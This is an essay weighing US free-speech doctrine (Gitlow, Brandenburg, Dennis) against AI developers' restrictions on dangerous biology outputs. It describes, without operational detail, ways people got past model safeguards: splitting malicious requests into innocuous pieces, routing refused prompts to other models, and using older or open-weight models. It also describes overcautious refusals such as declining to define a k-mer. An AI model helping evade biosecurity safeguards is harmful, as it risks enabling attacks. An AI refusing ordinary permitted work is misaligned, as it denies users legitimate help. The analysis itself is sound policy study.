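# Bad tendency versus imminence: should AI developers restrict dangerous model outputs before any misuse occurs?

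## The question, and who is restricting whom

AI developers sometimes stop a model from answering a question because of what a user might do with the answer, even when they know of no one who has done harm with it. The hardest examples come from biology. Vaccine researchers ask questions such as how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily, and so would someone who wanted to start an epidemic. The developer usually knows very little about the user beyond the text of the request, and the model has to answer or decline within seconds.

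Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request that a user made in May 2026 to Claude, the US company's AI model. The user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease whose pain and fever can last for months, and it has no licensed treatment. An automated filter blocked the request. Anthropic's investigators only afterwards traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. They never established what the work was for. They were worried that the application placed the research at a military institute, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told reporters that nobody announces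 a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way," according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

Outside experts were no surer. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that studying the pathogens in Anthropic's cases is not suspicious in itself, because they are current public health threats. He added that the US military also funds infectious disease research. He thought it impossible to tell what connection, if any, the work in these cases had to a weapons program.

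In a related debate, American judges have argued for more than a century over when a state may punish someone for what their words might lead other people to do. Their answers differ mainly in how long the state has to wait before it can act.

### When to step in

A developer, a court or a government has several chances to act after a dangerous capability appears and before anyone gets hurt.

| Stage | What has happened by then | Example |
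|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | A model can help with a harmful task, and nobody has yet asked it to | A developer's own tests show that a new model could help to design a pathogen |
| Someone tries to use it | A person asks for help that could serve a harmful end, for reasons the developer cannot confirm | The chikungunya grant application |
| Harm is close | A particular person has a plan and the means to carry it out soon | A user names a building, says the attack is tonight and asks for advice |
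| Harm has happened | There are victims, and the argument is about blame | A family sues the developer after a death |

Further down the table, the evidence is better but there is less time left to prevent harm. A developer that acts as soon as the capability exists restricts every user, nearly all of them harmless, while one that waits until harm is close restricts a few.

Under the bad tendency test, a state may punish speech whose natural tendency is to bring about a harm, however remote. This lets the state act early. In *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction for revolutionary advocacy without any evidence that the advocacy had had an effect. The rival standard makes the state wait until harm is close. It began as the clear and present danger test, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes set out in 1919. Its modern form is the imminence test of *Brandenburg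 v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

These tests fit the table only loosely. Benjamin Gitlow had published something, whereas a developer that restricts a capability because of test results acts before any user has typed anything. Still, the chikungunya block fairly clearly fits bad tendency better than imminence, since by Anthropic's own account the company stepped in well before harm was close. Anthropic took its biology cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked research groups that routinely get around its controls.

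### Why the request is hard to judge

Biologists call knowledge dual-use when it serves beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as the most obvious case, because scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Advice on growing the pathogen is the same whoever receives it.

The importance of such advice depends on uplift, the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, but safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical, so the uplift was small. But its tests of Claude Fable 5, a far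 stronger model it released in June 2026, indicated that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else."

Uplift is hard to measure because it compares what a person did with what they would have managed without the model, which nobody can observe. Specialists disagree about it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments understate the risk because they put too much faith in tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions supposedly cannot convey. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. A model's score on a biology test does not by itself show how many more attacks to expect, so GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates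 and base rates to estimate that number from the score. It also notes how much experts still disagree about the danger from lone attackers. A developer that acts at the earliest stage is relying on estimates like these.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher recalls that Anthropic's Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is, but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses the same week. A *k*-mer is a stretch of DNA *k* letters long, and students learn the term early in courses on analyzing genomes.

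The *k*-mer refusal was plainly a mistake. The chikungunya block is harder to classify because Anthropic does not know whether the applicants wanted a vaccine, in which case the filter stopped legitimate science, or a weapon, in which case it worked as intended. In dual-use fields, a developer cannot reliably count how many of its blocks were mistakes.

### From refusal to withholding

Restrictions range from a model refusing a request to a developer never releasing a model to the public. Refusal, which developers train into the model, is the mildest form. It works best when people are open about what they want. When an Iranian group used Claude to build malware, Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, according to Anthropic, but the safeguards worked less well once the group split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

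A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and triggers a block when they fall in a restricted category. The developer writes rules about what is allowed, trains the classifier on examples and decides how cautious to make it. Anthropic says it deliberately adds a safety margin, so that the classifier also blocks questions that are very likely benign but close to the boundary. The company therefore chose to accept some false positives, in addition to those that are simply errors.

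With a fallback, the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model. If a biology question triggers Fable 5's classifier, for example, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. This is gentler on an individual user than a flat refusal, but it can lead to broader restrictions, because a developer with a fallback can more easily keep its best model from answering questions on a whole subject. Anthropic did this with almost all of biology when it released Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

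Under trusted access, the developer vets the person or organization instead of judging each request by its content, then gives those who pass capabilities that it keeps from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams and life scientists who pass a verification program can use Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. The argument for this approach is based on the dual-use problem. Anthropic reasons that if highly technical text does not reveal intent, a classifier cannot both allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones, so the developer needs to know something about the customer.

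The strictest step is to withhold the model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, citing a large increase in capabilities. It shared the model with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so even this was partly trusted access. A company that withheld a model from everyone might not disclose that it existed.

### Company restrictions and government restrictions

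The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. Two producers, DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Melendez, sued the private corporation that ran Manhattan's public access television channels after it suspended them, claiming that it had punished them for the content of a film. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), where Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors." The First Amendment therefore gives users no claim against an AI developer that withholds outputs. As Gounder points out, no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request.

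The U.S. Supreme Court recognizes exceptions. A private body can count as part of the state if it exercises a power that traditionally belongs to the state alone, if the government compels it to act, or if the government acts jointly with it. These exceptions could matter for AI. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes an access program for life scientists that the company is setting up in partnership with the US government. A partnership does not by itself turn a company's decisions into the government's, but it makes the two harder to separate than when Anthropic's engineers tuned the company's own classifier.

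A developer is free to withhold outputs, so the remaining questions are whether it should, whether a government may order it to, and whether a government may forbid it to. The Constitution limits what governments can demand, but has no bearing on whether a company acts wisely.

In 2026 US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5, and Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, reported that the company was preparing to restore it once the government had lifted them. Courts can also put pressure on developers. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, argues that court-ordered damages for speech are government action too, a principle the Supreme Court established for newspapers in 1964. An AI developer cannot check every answer the way a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, so a developer that fears lawsuits will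 be tempted to close off whole subjects. Tone writes as an advocate and works for FIRE, a free-speech group, but the worry is reasonable because a restriction made under threat of ruinous damages is hardly voluntary. Anthropic, however, says it has biology blocks because misuse could be catastrophic.

The least settled of these questions is whether a government may forbid a developer from withholding outputs. Kavanaugh's phrase about protecting private actors suggests a company would have an argument against a law forcing its model to answer. But the justices in *Halleck* expressly did not decide how far the First Amendment protects a cable operator or an internet provider from a law that makes it carry other people's speech. A developer would also have to persuade a court that a model's outputs are the developer's speech.

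### What a company can learn from a rule about jailing speakers

Nobody goes to prison when Claude declines to answer, but the law on dangerous speech is still relevant to the developer's choice because judges and developers both act on predicted harm. Each must guess from some words what other people will do. Either can act too early and stop something harmless, or wait for better evidence until it is too late. The legal tests also draw attention to whether anyone has to make a finding about the particular person, which is easy to miss in a technical discussion. Under a tendency standard, nobody has to show that this speaker was likely to cause harm. A classifier that blocks a topic works in much the same way, since it stops a request because of its subject, without any finding about the user.

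The main difference is that a refused user suffers no punishment and can often look elsewhere. The researcher at bede.im tried this with a colleague's question about saponin, a compound laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample so they can study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers have published the parameters. The colleague, an expert in the method, graded the best open-weight answers at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. One of the 85 percent answers cost five cents. This was one prompt and one grader, but it shows that a determined user can get around a refusal with little effort or money.

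The people behind the chikungunya request had the same idea. Anthropic found that their platform's developer had built software to send a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to government authorities, which is somewhat closer to punishment than refusing is. The operator was back within days, and Claude later gave editorial help on the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

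If a user can get an equally good answer from another model, a refusal does the user little harm but also prevents little misuse. When no other model is good enough, as Anthropic believes is the case with Fable 5, a block might stop an attack, but it also leaves a vaccine researcher whose request is blocked without an adequate alternative.

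## Gitlow v. New York: punishing advocacy before any disturbance

Justice Edward Sanford's majority opinion in *Gitlow* is the classic judicial argument for acting on a danger before it is imminent. Sanford defended New York's jailing of a man for publishing a manifesto, without evidence that anyone had acted on it. His reasons also apply well to an AI developer that blocks questions about viruses, and so do some of their weaknesses.

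### The manifesto and the trial

In June 1919, ninety delegates from twenty states met in New York City to organize the Left Wing Section of the Socialist Party, a faction that had given up on reaching socialism through legislation. They elected a National Council, which included Benjamin Gitlow, and gave it the task of adopting a manifesto. Gitlow was business manager of the faction's newspaper, *The Revolutionary Age*. He took the manuscript to the printer, paid for 16,000 copies and directed the employees who mailed them. He also traveled around the state speaking for the faction's principles.

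The Left Wing Manifesto called on workers to turn industrial strikes into political ones, and eventually into a revolution that would destroy the parliamentary state. It pointed to recent strikes in Seattle and Winnipeg as a beginning. A witness testified at trial that the Winnipeg strike had stopped or badly reduced transport, mail and fire protection. But the manifesto placed the revolution well in the future. It said the present was "not the moment of revolution" and the final struggle might last for "years and tens of years."

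New York prosecuted Gitlow under a 1902 law against criminal anarchy, the doctrine that people should overthrow organized government by force, assassination or any other unlawful means. The law made it a felony to advocate the doctrine, or to print or knowingly circulate it. The trial judge told the jurors that a historical essay or a prophecy would not break the law unless it also taught or urged unlawful action. He refused to tell them that, for a conviction, the manifesto had to urge "some definite or immediate act or acts," or that it had to be likely to incite particular people. Gitlow called no witnesses, and the jury convicted him.

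When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Sanford wrote that there was "no evidence of any effect" from the manifesto. Gitlow's lawyers based their appeal on this lack of evidence. They challenged the law rather than the verdict, arguing that a state may restrict speech only when it has a causal link to serious harm that has happened, been attempted, or is likely. Because New York's law took no account of circumstances, they considered it unconstitutional.

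The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Lawyers now remember the case largely for a different point, that the Constitution protects free speech against the states as well as Congress. Sanford only assumed this, but an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University treats *Gitlow* as the start of the Court's process of applying most of the Bill of Rights to the states. Gitlow went back to prison briefly. Governor Alfred E. Smith pardoned him, and he left prison in December 1925, according to Constituting America's *Gitlow v. New York (1925) And Bradenburg v. Ohio (1969) (Part 2)*.

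### Sanford's case for acting early

Sanford thought the manifesto went beyond theory and prediction and was "the language of direct incitement." Such speech inherently endangers the public peace, he wrote, and the danger is no less real because nobody can accurately foresee the effect of a given utterance. He reasoned that a state therefore does not have to weigh each one "in the nice balance of a jeweler's scale." He compared revolutionary speech to a spark that smoulders for a time and then bursts into a great fire, and he thought a state acts reasonably when it puts out the spark without waiting for the fire.

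He took his final argument from an Illinois case, *People v. Lloyd*. If a state had to wait until the danger became certain, its right to protect itself would begin only when it was overthrown, and by then it would have no prosecutors or courts to enforce the law.

An AI developer could use nearly all of this reasoning. It cannot foresee what a particular user will do with an answer about growing a virus, and it cannot investigate millions of requests individually. The argument against waiting too long is, if anything, stronger for a pathogen than for a manifesto, because an epidemic can spread without the many willing people a revolution needs, and no prosecution afterwards can undo it.

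However, the *Lloyd* passage supports less than Sanford took from it. It shows that waiting for certainty would be foolish, but Gitlow's lawyers wanted only evidence that harm was at least likely. A state can wait until a danger is likely, or close, and still have courts to enforce the law. Sanford's argument leaves out the wide range between certainty and no evidence at all.

Sanford's point about foresight has a similar problem. If nobody can predict what an utterance will do, there is reason to doubt that it is dangerous as well as reason to fear it. Sanford needed another reason to believe the danger was serious enough, and he relied on the judgment of New York's legislature.

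### Judging the category instead of the utterance

Sanford reasoned that the legislature, by passing the 1902 law, had determined that advocating violent overthrow of the government was dangerous enough to punish. Courts had to give that determination "great weight" and could reject it only if it was arbitrary or unreasonable.

He went on to say that once a legislature has validly judged a class of utterances dangerous, whether a particular utterance is likely to cause the harm "is not open to consideration." The prosecution has to show only that the utterance belongs to the class and is not too trivial to warrant legal action. Proof that no reader took the manifesto seriously would therefore probably not have helped Gitlow.

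Sanford also used this reasoning to set aside the clear and present danger test, which Gitlow's lawyers had relied on. He said the test was meant for laws that prohibit acts, such as obstructing the draft, without mentioning speech. Under such a law, the legislature hasn't judged how dangerous the words are, so a court has to, but New York's legislature had already made that judgment. Oddly, this meant a legislature could avoid the test by naming the speech it wanted to punish.

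A category-wide block on biology questions works the same way. It stops a student preparing for an exam at the same point as someone planning an attack, even though the student is harmless.

A classifier that blocks a whole subject is cruder than New York's law in one respect, because it has no exemption for academic discussion. Sanford stressed that the law did not cover academic discussion or historical essays, and the jury had to find that Gitlow's manifesto urged people to act. In biology, academic discussion is presumably most of what the classifier blocks.

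There is still a good argument for judging by category. Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, distinguishes whether one speech act caused one event from whether a class of speech acts, such as publishing bomb-making instructions, makes a class of events more frequent. These two questions can have different answers. Suppose one in ten million responses about some laboratory technique enables a serious attack. A judge who examined the responses one by one would allow them all, because each is unlikely to do harm, but a model that gave a hundred million of them would enable about ten attacks.

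A developer has more reason than New York did to make rules for whole categories of output, because Gitlow printed 16,000 copies of a single text, while a model gives many different answers. But on the same made-up figures, blocking a category would also stop 9,999,999 harmless answers for every harmful one, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace the one in ten million.

It matters who makes that estimate. Norton (2025), in *Suspicion, Deference, and the First Amendment*, criticizes the Court for failing to explain why it deferred to the legislature's view that this speech was dangerous by its nature. She accepts that there can be principled reasons both for and against deferring to a government on such questions. Norton (2024), in *Deference, Suspicion, and the First Amendment*, suggests a way to choose, based on the political scientist Russell Hardin's idea that people decide whom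 to distrust from experience of the other party's motives and competence.

An AI developer is fairly competent to judge which outputs are dangerous, because it can test its own model and knows more about the results than a legislature would. Its motives are less clear. It may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but it also wants to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. It is also unelected and can block a subject without holding a hearing.

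Coleman (2024) defends the deference to legislatures in *Gitlow*, which most scholars reject. She suggests that when the Supreme Court moved away from that deference, it cut its free speech law off from the community's changing norms. Her argument is for trusting elected bodies, so a company cannot use it to justify its own restrictions.

A company can change its rules faster than legislatures and courts can change the law. The law that Gitlow broke was seventeen years old when he published, and the Supreme Court ruled six years later. A developer can redraw a classifier's boundary in weeks, and Anthropic has already narrowed its biology block on Fable 5. A badly drawn category may therefore do less lasting damage at a company than in a statute, provided the company looks for its mistakes. But the company can widen a block just as quickly, and a blocked user, unlike Gitlow, has no court to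 appeal to.

### From Patterson to Abrams

The tendency rule was old by 1925. vLex's *Bad Tendency Test* traces it to the eighteenth-century English law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to criticize the government because criticism might contribute to the government's eventual collapse. American judges were receptive to this reasoning. Rabban (2020) describes judicial hostility toward free speech at every level of the courts, in every region and on every topic.

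Holmes, who dissented in *Gitlow*, had himself written one of the leading tendency opinions. Thomas Patterson, a Colorado publisher, had printed articles and a cartoon attacking the motives of the state's supreme court, whose judges he accused of helping to seat Republicans in offices that Democrats had won. The court fined him for contempt, though he offered to prove that the articles were true. In *Patterson v. Colorado* (1907), Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that truth was no defense. A court could punish a publication about a pending case that it regarded as "tending toward" interference with justice, without proof that the publication had influenced a judge.

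Holmes also read free speech guarantees narrowly. In a passage reproduced in FIRE's *Patterson v. Colorado*, he said their main purpose was to prevent "previous restraints" on publication. They did not stop a government from later punishing what it considered "contrary to the public welfare." On that view, a government order to filter a model's answers would be more suspect than a later prosecution, because the filter stops the words before anyone reads them. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the public welfare could not override constitutional privileges.

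The rule in *Patterson* at least applied only while a case was pending. Holmes said that once a case was over, people could criticize a court as freely as they could criticize anyone else. In *Gitlow* the feared harm was a revolution at some unknown date, so the restriction had no end point.

Holmes introduced the clear and present danger test in March 1919, in *Schenck v. United States*. Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, had helped mail 15,000 leaflets against the draft during the First World War. Holmes wrote that the government could punish words if, in the circumstances, they created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress could prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree."

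Holmes applied this strict-sounding test loosely. He cited no draftee whom the leaflets had persuaded. He inferred from the leaflets' content that Schenck meant them to obstruct the draft, and he relied heavily on the country being at war. The Court unanimously upheld the conviction. A tendency test would very likely have produced the same result, and Sanford later cited *Schenck* as a case about the "natural tendency and probable effect" of words.

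By November Holmes was dissenting in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), in which the majority upheld twenty-year sentences for Jacob Abrams and other socialists. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism* that the defendants distributed a circular in English and Yiddish against American intervention in the Russian Revolution. It told munitions workers that they were making bullets to kill their own people in Russia. Justice John Clarke reasoned for the majority that people are accountable for the likely effects of their acts, and that a strike in the munitions factories would have hurt the war against Germany whatever the defendants thought about Russia.

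Holmes answered that a person intends a result only if it is the aim of the act. He imagined a patriot who argues that the country is making too many cannon. If the patriot succeeds and the war effort suffers, nobody would call the argument a crime. Much dual-use research is similar. A vaccine scientist who publishes a method may know that it could help an attacker without aiming to help one.

He then argued that the First Amendment let Congress limit the expression of opinion only when there was a "present danger of immediate evil" or an intent to bring one about, and that no one could find such a danger in "a silly leaflet by an unknown man." He thought the government should wait because the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in competition with other ideas. Time and argument can usually correct bad advice, so stepping in is justified only when an emergency leaves no time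 for argument.

Scholars still dispute whether Holmes had changed his mind. He insisted in *Abrams* that the Court had decided *Schenck* correctly. Milestone Documents' *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr.: Dissent in Abrams v. United States* partly credits his tighter test in *Abrams* to the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, whose article had claimed that Holmes meant his original test to rule out punishment for bad tendency. Chafee had misread *Schenck*, but Holmes used his argument to support the tighter test. The "clear and present danger" of *Schenck* became "a clear and imminent danger" in *Abrams* that would bring about the harm "forthwith." In his *Gitlow* dissent, Holmes returned to the *Schenck* wording, which had supported a conviction in 1919, and used it to argue against Gitlow's conviction. A developer's policy of blocking only "serious" risks could likewise become stricter or looser without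 a change to its wording.

### Holmes's dissent in Gitlow

Holmes's dissent in *Gitlow*, which Justice Louis Brandeis joined, is about 500 words long. He began by applying *Schenck*, even though Sanford had set it aside. He found no present danger that the "admittedly small minority" who shared Gitlow's views would try to overthrow the government by force.

Holmes then responded to the claim that the manifesto was an incitement: "Every idea is an incitement." He reasoned that someone who believes an idea will act on it unless another belief outweighs it or the person lacks the energy. In his view, the only difference between stating an opinion and inciting in the narrower sense is how enthusiastic the speaker is about the result. If Holmes was right, the distinction the trial judge had asked the jury to make between teaching a doctrine and urging action could not support Sanford's argument.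 Krotoszynski (2026) argues in *Gitlow Revisited* that if every idea can incite, a government with unlimited power to punish incitement can suppress any idea it dislikes.

Sanford had asked whether the manifesto was a spark, but Holmes looked at whether the circumstances would allow it to start a fire. Whatever one thought of the "redundant discourse before us," he wrote, it had "no chance of starting a present conflagration."

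Blocher, in *Gitlow as a Guide to Holmes*, focuses on the words "before us" in this sentence. He connects them to the question of whether broad legislative classifications or judges in particular cases can better assess the harms of speech. On his reading, Holmes may favor assessing each case individually. Sanford had ruled that out, so the point is central to their disagreement. Blocher also asks whether Holmes meant to protect only harmless speech. The remark about the conflagration could suggest so, since Holmes there defends the manifesto on the ground that it would not work.

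In the next sentence of the dissent, however, Holmes wrote that if the dominant forces in the community eventually come to accept proletarian dictatorship, free speech means that such beliefs should "be given their chance and have their way." Lakier (2024) finds this a strange thing for a dissenting judge to say. In *Abrams*, Holmes had done all he could to make the defendants look harmless, but in *Gitlow* he insisted that the government would have to tolerate the threat even if it were real. She argues that American law has never fully accepted this idea, and that it would be better if it had, despite the risks.

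That argument is hard to extend to pathogens. Holmes was writing about beliefs, which gain power as people accept them and which others can dispute. A method of making a virus more transmissible works even if few people support it and others argue well against it. Holmes had acknowledged this limit in *Abrams*, where he said he was speaking "only of expressions of opinion and exhortations." His argument therefore only weakly supports the view that a model should answer every technical question. His insistence on looking at the particular case is easier to apply here.

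Holmes ended by conceding that he would have seen the case differently if New York had charged Gitlow with trying to start an uprising "at once" rather than at some unknown later date. The law might deal with such an attempt, although he would still have asked whether the publication could have produced any result. But the indictment alleged "the publication and nothing more."

Even on Holmes's view, the state can act before violence occurs if someone is using words to try to bring about harm immediately. Holmes would presumably have accepted a model's refusal to help a user who says an attack is planned for tonight, because that user has stated both a harmful purpose and a time. The people behind the chikungunya application did not state a harmful purpose or a time.

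### How little danger is enough

Sanford never said how probable a harm has to be; it was enough that a spark *may* start a fire. The legislature must not act arbitrarily and the utterance must not be trivial, but neither condition sets a minimum chance of harm.

The expected harm of an utterance is the probability that it leads to harm multiplied by the size of that harm. When the harm is the overthrow of the government, the expected harm can look alarming even if the probability is tiny. Sanford did not compare it with the value of the speech that the public loses. A rule that allowed restriction only when the expected harm exceeded that value would sometimes protect the speech, and the Court adopted roughly this weighing in the *Dennis* formula of 1951. Under Sanford's reasoning, almost any probability above zero justifies restriction, as long as the legislature takes the danger seriously.

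Sanford's reasoning would let states punish a great deal of speech. He said it was beyond question that a state may punish speech that tends "to corrupt public morals." He also cited with approval a decision that let a state punish people for teaching that citizens should not help the United States fight a war. A legislature that considered pacifism dangerous could ban its advocacy, and a pacifist could not defend himself by showing that he had no followers.

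The same reasoning has no obvious limit in biology. Someone making a weapon would have to grow a pathogen, keep equipment sterile and perhaps analyze a genome. A developer who reasoned like Sanford could block questions about all of these, even a request to explain what a *k*-mer is, because any answer might contribute to a catastrophe.

Developers do not usually reason in quite this way. When Anthropic restricted Fable 5, it had test results pointing to uplift, which is more evidence than New York offered about the manifesto. Uplift can also set a rough lower limit on what to restrict. If an explanation is in every introductory textbook, a model adds almost nothing by repeating it, however dangerous the subject.

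Krotoszynski would set the minimum much higher. He argues that the government should have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that speech of any kind caused serious harm, or was highly likely to, before treating it as a crime, so a bad tendency would not be enough. That seems right when the penalty is prison, but it would be a reckless rule for releasing a model. If a developer believed that unrestricted answers carried a one percent chance of starting an epidemic, hardly anyone would want it to wait until the chance was high.

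A sensible minimum for developers is therefore somewhere between Sanford's and Krotoszynski's, and it should depend on the size of the harm and on what legitimate users lose. The Supreme Court did not settle on a firm minimum for political advocacy until *Brandenburg*, 44 years after Gitlow lost.

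## Brandenburg v. Ohio: the imminence test, and how it fits a general-purpose model

The main argument for the imminence test comes from a separate opinion that Brandeis wrote, and Holmes joined, in *Whitney v. California*. Anita Whitney had attended a meeting in Oakland to organize a branch of a communist party. California convicted her under a law against joining groups that advocated crime or violence as a means of political change, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1927. Sanford again wrote for the majority and again deferred to the legislature. Brandeis's opinion, excerpted at length in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*, expands on a point Holmes had made briefly in *Abrams* about why it should matter how soon a harm will come.

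### Brandeis's reason for waiting

Brandeis explained that a state ordinarily may not ban a doctrine that most of its citizens consider false and dangerous, because public discussion usually gives people enough protection against bad doctrines. If opponents have time to expose a falsehood, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." He would therefore call a danger clear and present only if the harm might come before people could discuss the matter fully.

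Brandeis also required the harm to be fairly serious. He imagined a society that taught pedestrians they had a moral right to cross other people's unfenced wasteland. He thought a state could hardly make it a felony to join such a society, even if a trespass were about to follow. He also rejected the deference to legislatures that Sanford had shown in *Gitlow*. When a legislature declares some kind of speech dangerous, Brandeis wrote, it creates only a presumption, which a defendant can rebut by showing that there was no emergency. Whitney had not tried to show this at her trial, where witnesses had described a conspiracy by other radicals to commit serious crimes. Brandeis therefore voted to let her conviction stand.

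His argument rests on the premise that dangerous speech does its harm by persuading people. Someone who read Gitlow's manifesto would have to be convinced by it before acting, and in the meantime a friend or a newspaper might change their mind.

The premise fails for a protocol for growing a dangerous virus because the protocol works without persuading anyone. Holmes's argument about beliefs fails for the same reason. More speech can still help, for example if biologists publish research on a vaccine. But a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a reply to a pamphlet, and the biologists would have to know which virus to prepare for.

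One can drop the premise and generalize Brandeis's reasoning to the principle that a government should hold back as long as a gentler remedy might work. For a manifesto, that remedy is argument, which remains available until shortly before any violence. For a pathogen, it might be a police investigation or a supplier's refusal to sell the materials, and either can remain effective for weeks or months after a model has answered. But the developer controls neither of these and may never hear from the user again, so its last chance to prevent the harm may be when the user makes the request, long before the harm is imminent.

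### The Dennis formula

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951) concerned eleven leaders of the American Communist Party. Prosecutors charged them with agreeing to organize the party and to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, not with attempting to overthrow it. After a nine-month trial, the judge told the jurors to convict only if the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit." The judge, not the jury, decided as a matter of law that an agreement made with that intent would be dangerous enough to punish.

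According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, Learned Hand, the chief judge of the appeals court, asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy "must wait" before acting. He resolved this by asking in each case whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies whatever restriction of speech is necessary to avoid the danger. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted this formula in an opinion that three other justices joined, and the Court upheld the convictions six to two.

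Vinson said he was applying the clear and present danger test, but he largely dropped the requirement that the danger be present. He wrote that the government did not have to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed." Under the formula, the timing of a harm matters only if it affects how probable or grave the harm is.

Under the formula, the government may restrict speech when *p* × *G* is greater than *L*, where *p* is the probability that the speech leads to the harm, *G* is the size of the harm, and *L* is the loss from restricting the speech. The numbers in the table are invented, since neither Hand nor Vinson used any. They measure the loss of speech in lives, which is crude but makes the two sides comparable.

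| | Chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Loss from restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary manifesto | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | Leave it alone |
| Pathogen protocol | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 1 | Restrict it |

The two harms are equally improbable, and neither has to be imminent. The results differ only because the epidemic would kill a thousand times as many people as the uprising. Dividing the loss by the number of deaths gives the lowest probability of harm that would justify a restriction, which is one in 10,000 for the manifesto and one in 10 million for the protocol. The formula sets a minimum probability, which Sanford never did, but for a large enough catastrophe that minimum is so low that a developer could justify a restriction years before any harm would occur.

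For an AI developer, *p* should be the probability that the answer adds, which depends on uplift. Suppose an attacker has nine chances in ten million of succeeding without the model and ten with it. The answer adds only one in ten million, so the expected deaths from answering fall from ten to one, which no longer exceeds the loss. Hand's formula also justifies only the restriction "necessary" to avoid the danger. If a developer could remove most of the danger by giving the protocol only to vetted scientists, blocking it for everyone would go further than the formula allows.

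One objection is that someone has to guess the numbers. If the chance of an epidemic is one in 100 million, the protocol causes only a tenth of an expected death, and the developer should let the model answer. Nobody has seen enough AI-assisted attacks to tell a chance of one in a million from one in 100 million. An official who disliked the manifesto could claim that the uprising would grow into a civil war with ten million deaths, and the manifesto would then score as badly as the protocol.

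The loss is just as hard to estimate. If there is one chance in 100,000 that blocking the protocol delays a vaccine that would have saved a million people, the expected loss is ten lives, as many as the block is expected to save. Someone who multiplies guesses like these can reach almost any result, and the arithmetic will make it look more rigorous than it is.

Vinson's own reasoning had this weakness. The defendants had not attempted a revolution between 1945 and 1948, but he thought this did not disprove the danger, because they were ready to attempt one. His evidence of danger was largely uprisings in other countries and tense relations with the communist powers. He also refused to measure the danger by the chance of a successful revolution, because even a doomed attempt would damage the country. An attempt is more probable than a successful revolution, but also much less grave. Yet Vinson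 described the stakes as a society's ability to protect "its very structure," so he seems to have combined the gravity of an overthrow with the likelihood of an attempt.

Justice William Douglas dissented, complaining that the record contained no evidence of how strong the American communists were. In his view they had never made a serious showing in an election and were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas." Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions, but he objected to using the clear and present danger test in this case. He wanted to keep it for simpler ones, such as a hot-headed speech on a street corner. To forecast a revolution, he wrote, judges would have to predict the effect of propaganda and the decline of governments, and he thought a doctrine must be unsound if judges could apply it only by making "a prophecy of that sort." His objection also applies to Vinson's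 formula.

A developer has better evidence than Vinson had, because it can test how much its model helps people with particular laboratory tasks. But it cannot learn from those tests how many people want to start an epidemic, or how many of them would persist through months of difficult work. The formula is probably more useful for exposing a developer's assumptions than for deciding what to block. If a company published its estimates of *p*, *G* and *L*, outside biologists could at least say which one they thought was wrong.

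### Brandenburg and Hess

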